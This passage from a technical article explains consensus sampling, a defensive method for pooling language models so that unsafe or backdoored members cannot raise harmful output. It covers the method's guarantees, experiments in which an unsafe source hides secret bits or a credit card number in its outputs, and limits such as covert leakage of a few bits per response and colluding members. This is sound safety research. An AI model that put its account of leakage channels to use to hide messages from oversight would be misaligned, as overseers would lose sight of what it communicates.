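Under the first attack, the safe member gives the harmful response a probability of one in a million, and the logarithmic pool raises this to roughly its square root, one in a thousand. The multiplicative pool does much worse because ordinary responses are rare under both members, while the harmful response is rare under only the safe member.

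Under the second attack, the harmful response is the only one to which both members give nonzero probability, so any rule that multiplies their probabilities or takes the minimum must return it unless the rule can abstain. Consensus sampling is the only rule in the table that can abstain, and here it does so more than 99.999% of the time.

The second attack works even without exact zeros or a large weight. Suppose the safe member is the feedback distribution h from the three-response example, which gives the harmful answer a probability of 1%. An unsafe member with a tenth of the weight can raise that probability to 94% in the logarithmic pool by giving the other two answers 10⁻³⁰ each.

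### The median rule

Kalai and colleagues first consider a simpler method: score each response by the median of its probabilities under the k members, then normalise the scores. If most members are safe, the median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that safe members give the response. The total score of the unsafe responses, before normalising, is therefore at most the sum of the safe members' risks.

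The scores of all responses add up to at least the safe members' overlap, Δ, which is the sum over all responses of the lowest probability that any safe member gives. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

risk ≤ (sum of the safe members' risks) / Δ.

If two of three members are safe, each with a risk of one in a million, and their overlap is 0.2, the median rule's risk is at most one in 100,000. But nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median rule's distribution. The bound also requires a safe majority and depends on how much the safe members overlap, and nobody knows which members are safe.

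### The sampling procedure and its guarantee

For consensus sampling, a developer chooses a number s of members to treat as safe, without saying which, and a maximum number of attempts R. At each attempt, the sampler picks one of the k members at random and draws a response y from it, which amounts to sampling from their equal-weight linear pool. It then looks up the probability of y under every member and accepts y with probability

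(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).

After R rejections it abstains.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Let m(y) be the mean of the s smallest probabilities of y. An attempt draws y with a probability equal to the mean of all k, so multiplying by the acceptance probability shows that it outputs y with probability m(y). Over R attempts, the probability of outputting y is at most R × m(y). For any choice of s members, m(y) is no higher than the mean probability that those members give y. Choosing the s safest members and summing over the unsafe responses gives

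risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest members).

The other members do not appear in this bound, so it holds whatever they do. It also holds for every possible set of unsafe responses, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as unsafe.

Let Z be the sum of m(y) over all responses. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the sampler abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, the chance that all R attempts fail. When it does answer, it returns y with probability m(y)/Z. Raising R makes abstention rarer but weakens the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less must have a weaker worst-case guarantee.

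With s = 1, the answers follow the normalised minimum. A single attempt then works like the pessimistic imitator described earlier, except that it abstains instead of asking for help. The next table applies this to the three-response example, with p and h as the two members.

| Response | Probability of drawing it | Chance of acceptance | Output per attempt | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
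| Useful answer | 0.550 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.820 |
| Refusal | 0.295 | 34% | 0.10 | 0.164 |
| Harmful answer | 0.155 | 6.5% | 0.01 | 0.016 |

Z is 0.61, so the sampler abstains 39% of the time with one attempt and 6% with three. With three attempts, it gives the harmful answer 1.5% of the time, within the guaranteed limit of 3%. The logarithmic pool gives the harmful answer 6.6% of the time, and the multiplicative pool 0.9%. The multiplicative pool is the safest of the three in this example, but it has no comparable limit if one of the members changes.

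When s = 1, one hostile member can force constant abstention by giving almost no probability to any response the others are likely to produce. A safe majority prevents this. If two of three members are safe and s = 2, the second-smallest probability of any response is at least the lower of the two safe members' probabilities, so Z is at least half the safe members' overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, the sampler abstains at most 35% of the time when R = 10 and at most 0.5% when R = 50.

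### Roots in copyright protection

Kalai and colleagues adapted the method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which describes a way to stop models from reciting copyrighted training text. A developer splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models was not trained on it. A combined model is "near access-free" if it stays within a chosen number of bits of the model that was not trained on the work.

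Vyas and colleagues give two ways of combining the models. The first is the normalised minimum, which makes no response more than 1/Z times as likely as it is under either model, where Z is one minus the total variation distance between the models. The second is the equal-weight logarithmic pool, which limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the pool and its probability under either model.

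In their example, each model recites its own memorised work half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. If neither model ever produces the other's work, both the minimum and the logarithmic pool remove the recitations. If each model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the other's work, the probability of each recitation is about 2 in a trillion under the minimum and about 1.4 in a million under the logarithmic pool.

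They also describe a version that draws a response from any model and rejects it if it is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under one of the safe models. They tested it on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training set. With k = 500, it rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The threshold can be this high because they estimate that a typical image has a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

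For text, Vyas and colleagues pooled the models token by token. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can fail with equal logarithmic weights. A model that is reproducing memorized text gives each next token a probability close to 1, so it dominates the pool. The paper's method recalculates the weights at every token and gives less weight to the model under which the text so far is more likely. In tests on pairs of models deliberately overtrained with 50 passes through 3,000 examples each, the method reduced copying by a factor of more than 25.

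These guarantees cover one response at a time. Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a user who knows nothing about the training data can still recover it word for word from a near access-free model, because a fixed series of prompts can extract a few bits at a time.

Consensus sampling has the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues show that it behaves as if the safe members had written R candidate responses and the unsafe members could only choose one of them or force an abstention. This choice among R + 1 options can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, an attacker can leak up to 2 bits per response, or 2,000 bits over 1,000 responses.

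### Two experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the sampler on strings of 64 bits, with three sources and s = 2. One safe source was uniform, and the other set each bit to one 52% of the time. The unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. Over 20,000 trials per setting, the sampler suppressed longer secrets more strongly, and raising R made it abstain less often. It could do little to suppress a one-bit secret, which a random string contains half the time.

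For a 16-bit secret, the formulas give an abstention rate of 56% at R = 1 and 6% at R = 5. At R = 5, the secret gets through about 3 times in 100,000, compared with a third of the time if one picks a source at random.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images. The 150 images with hidden numbers looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all of them. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and none at R = 4.

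This test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave all its probability to a single image that the others would almost never produce. With only 30 prompts, the results are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The experiment shows that the procedure works on real image probabilities, but it doesn't measure how often two different models would agree.

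### Overlap and shared faults

The distributions of different models may overlap very little, because models can phrase the same answer differently. Splitting the useful answer into two phrasings, as in the earlier example, lowers Z from 0.61 to 0.13 and raises the abstention rate at R = 3 from 6% to 66%.

Longer responses can make this worse. Suppose a text involves ten choices between two styles, and one model picks the first style 90% of the time while the other model picks it 10% of the time. If each choice is independent, the models' overlap is only 0.2%. But if each model sticks to whichever style it used first, the overlap is 20% at any length. Kalai and colleagues expect good language models to have some of this consistency.

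One proposal is to use the method for constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, where models can overlap more. Another proposal is to let a small trusted model write the response using short hints from larger models. The members would then share most of their wording, but the small model's abilities would limit the result.

If all the members are unsafe in the same way, the sampler is unsafe too. In a talk about the method, Kalai (2025) said that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and that a guarantee limiting the risk to ten times that is of little use. The guarantee is more useful for harms that an aligned model would almost never cause, such as a planted vulnerability. Training the members separately makes shared faults less likely, but it also tends to reduce their overlap, which makes the sampler abstain more often.

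### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) proposes a version of consensus sampling that always answers. It runs consensus sampling, but after R rejections it chooses among the rejected responses. It keeps the s candidates that had the highest acceptance probabilities (or all R, if R is smaller than s). For each candidate, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that members assign to it, and it returns the candidate with the largest total.

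Their risk bound is

R × (mean risk of the s safest members) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns an unsafe response. They assume a safe majority and a positive Z, and let R grow so that the second term becomes negligible. This works only if R is large compared with 1/Z. When the members barely overlap, the second term is close to ρ, which the proof does not limit.

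The added risk can be large even when the safe members agree completely. One example is the attack in which the unsafe member always gives the harmful response, with a second safe member added that is identical to the first. With s = 2 and R = 3, consensus sampling abstains 12.5% of the time and gives the harmful response about twice in a million. The new version gives it about 9% of the time, because the last step favours the response to which a single member assigns the highest probability. At R = 10, the new version gives the harmful response about once in 10,000.

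In experiments by Cui and colleagues, 83% of the new version's answers came from safe members. Consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time and returned a safe member's answer 20% of the time. When the unsafe members colluded, the share from safe members fell to 68% for the new version and 1.5% for consensus sampling. But these figures are based on which model produced each response and don't measure whether it was harmful. Consensus sampling often accepts an unsafe member's response because the safe members could easily have written it too. Cui and colleagues also simulated the unsafe members by altering the safe members' probabilities.

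### A base model and a reward as members

The sampler has to draw from each member distribution and calculate the exact probability of any response under it. A base model p allows both, but the human-feedback distribution h allows neither in practice, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible responses. A developer could replace h with the tuned model π, which allows both because it is an ordinary language model.

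With s = 1, which distribution is safer can depend on the kind of harm. Human feedback could guard against harmful text that is common on the web, while the base model could guard against a meaningless string that exploits an error in the reward. Neither protects against behaviour that both make likely, and the base model may fail to rule out bad behaviour. A tuned model also starts as a copy of its base model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive in both.

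The larger problem is that consensus sampling rejects most of the good but rare responses that finetuning is meant to make common. If a typical response from π is e¹⁰ times as likely under π as under p, only about 1 attempt in 22,000 succeeds. Vyas and colleagues' rejection rule is more practical here. A developer would draw from π and reject any response more than 2^k times as likely under π as under p, which is close to the cap on π(y)/p(y) discussed earlier. Such a cap also blocks good changes, so the threshold would have to be loose, and the check could catch only responses that are extremely unlikely under the base model.
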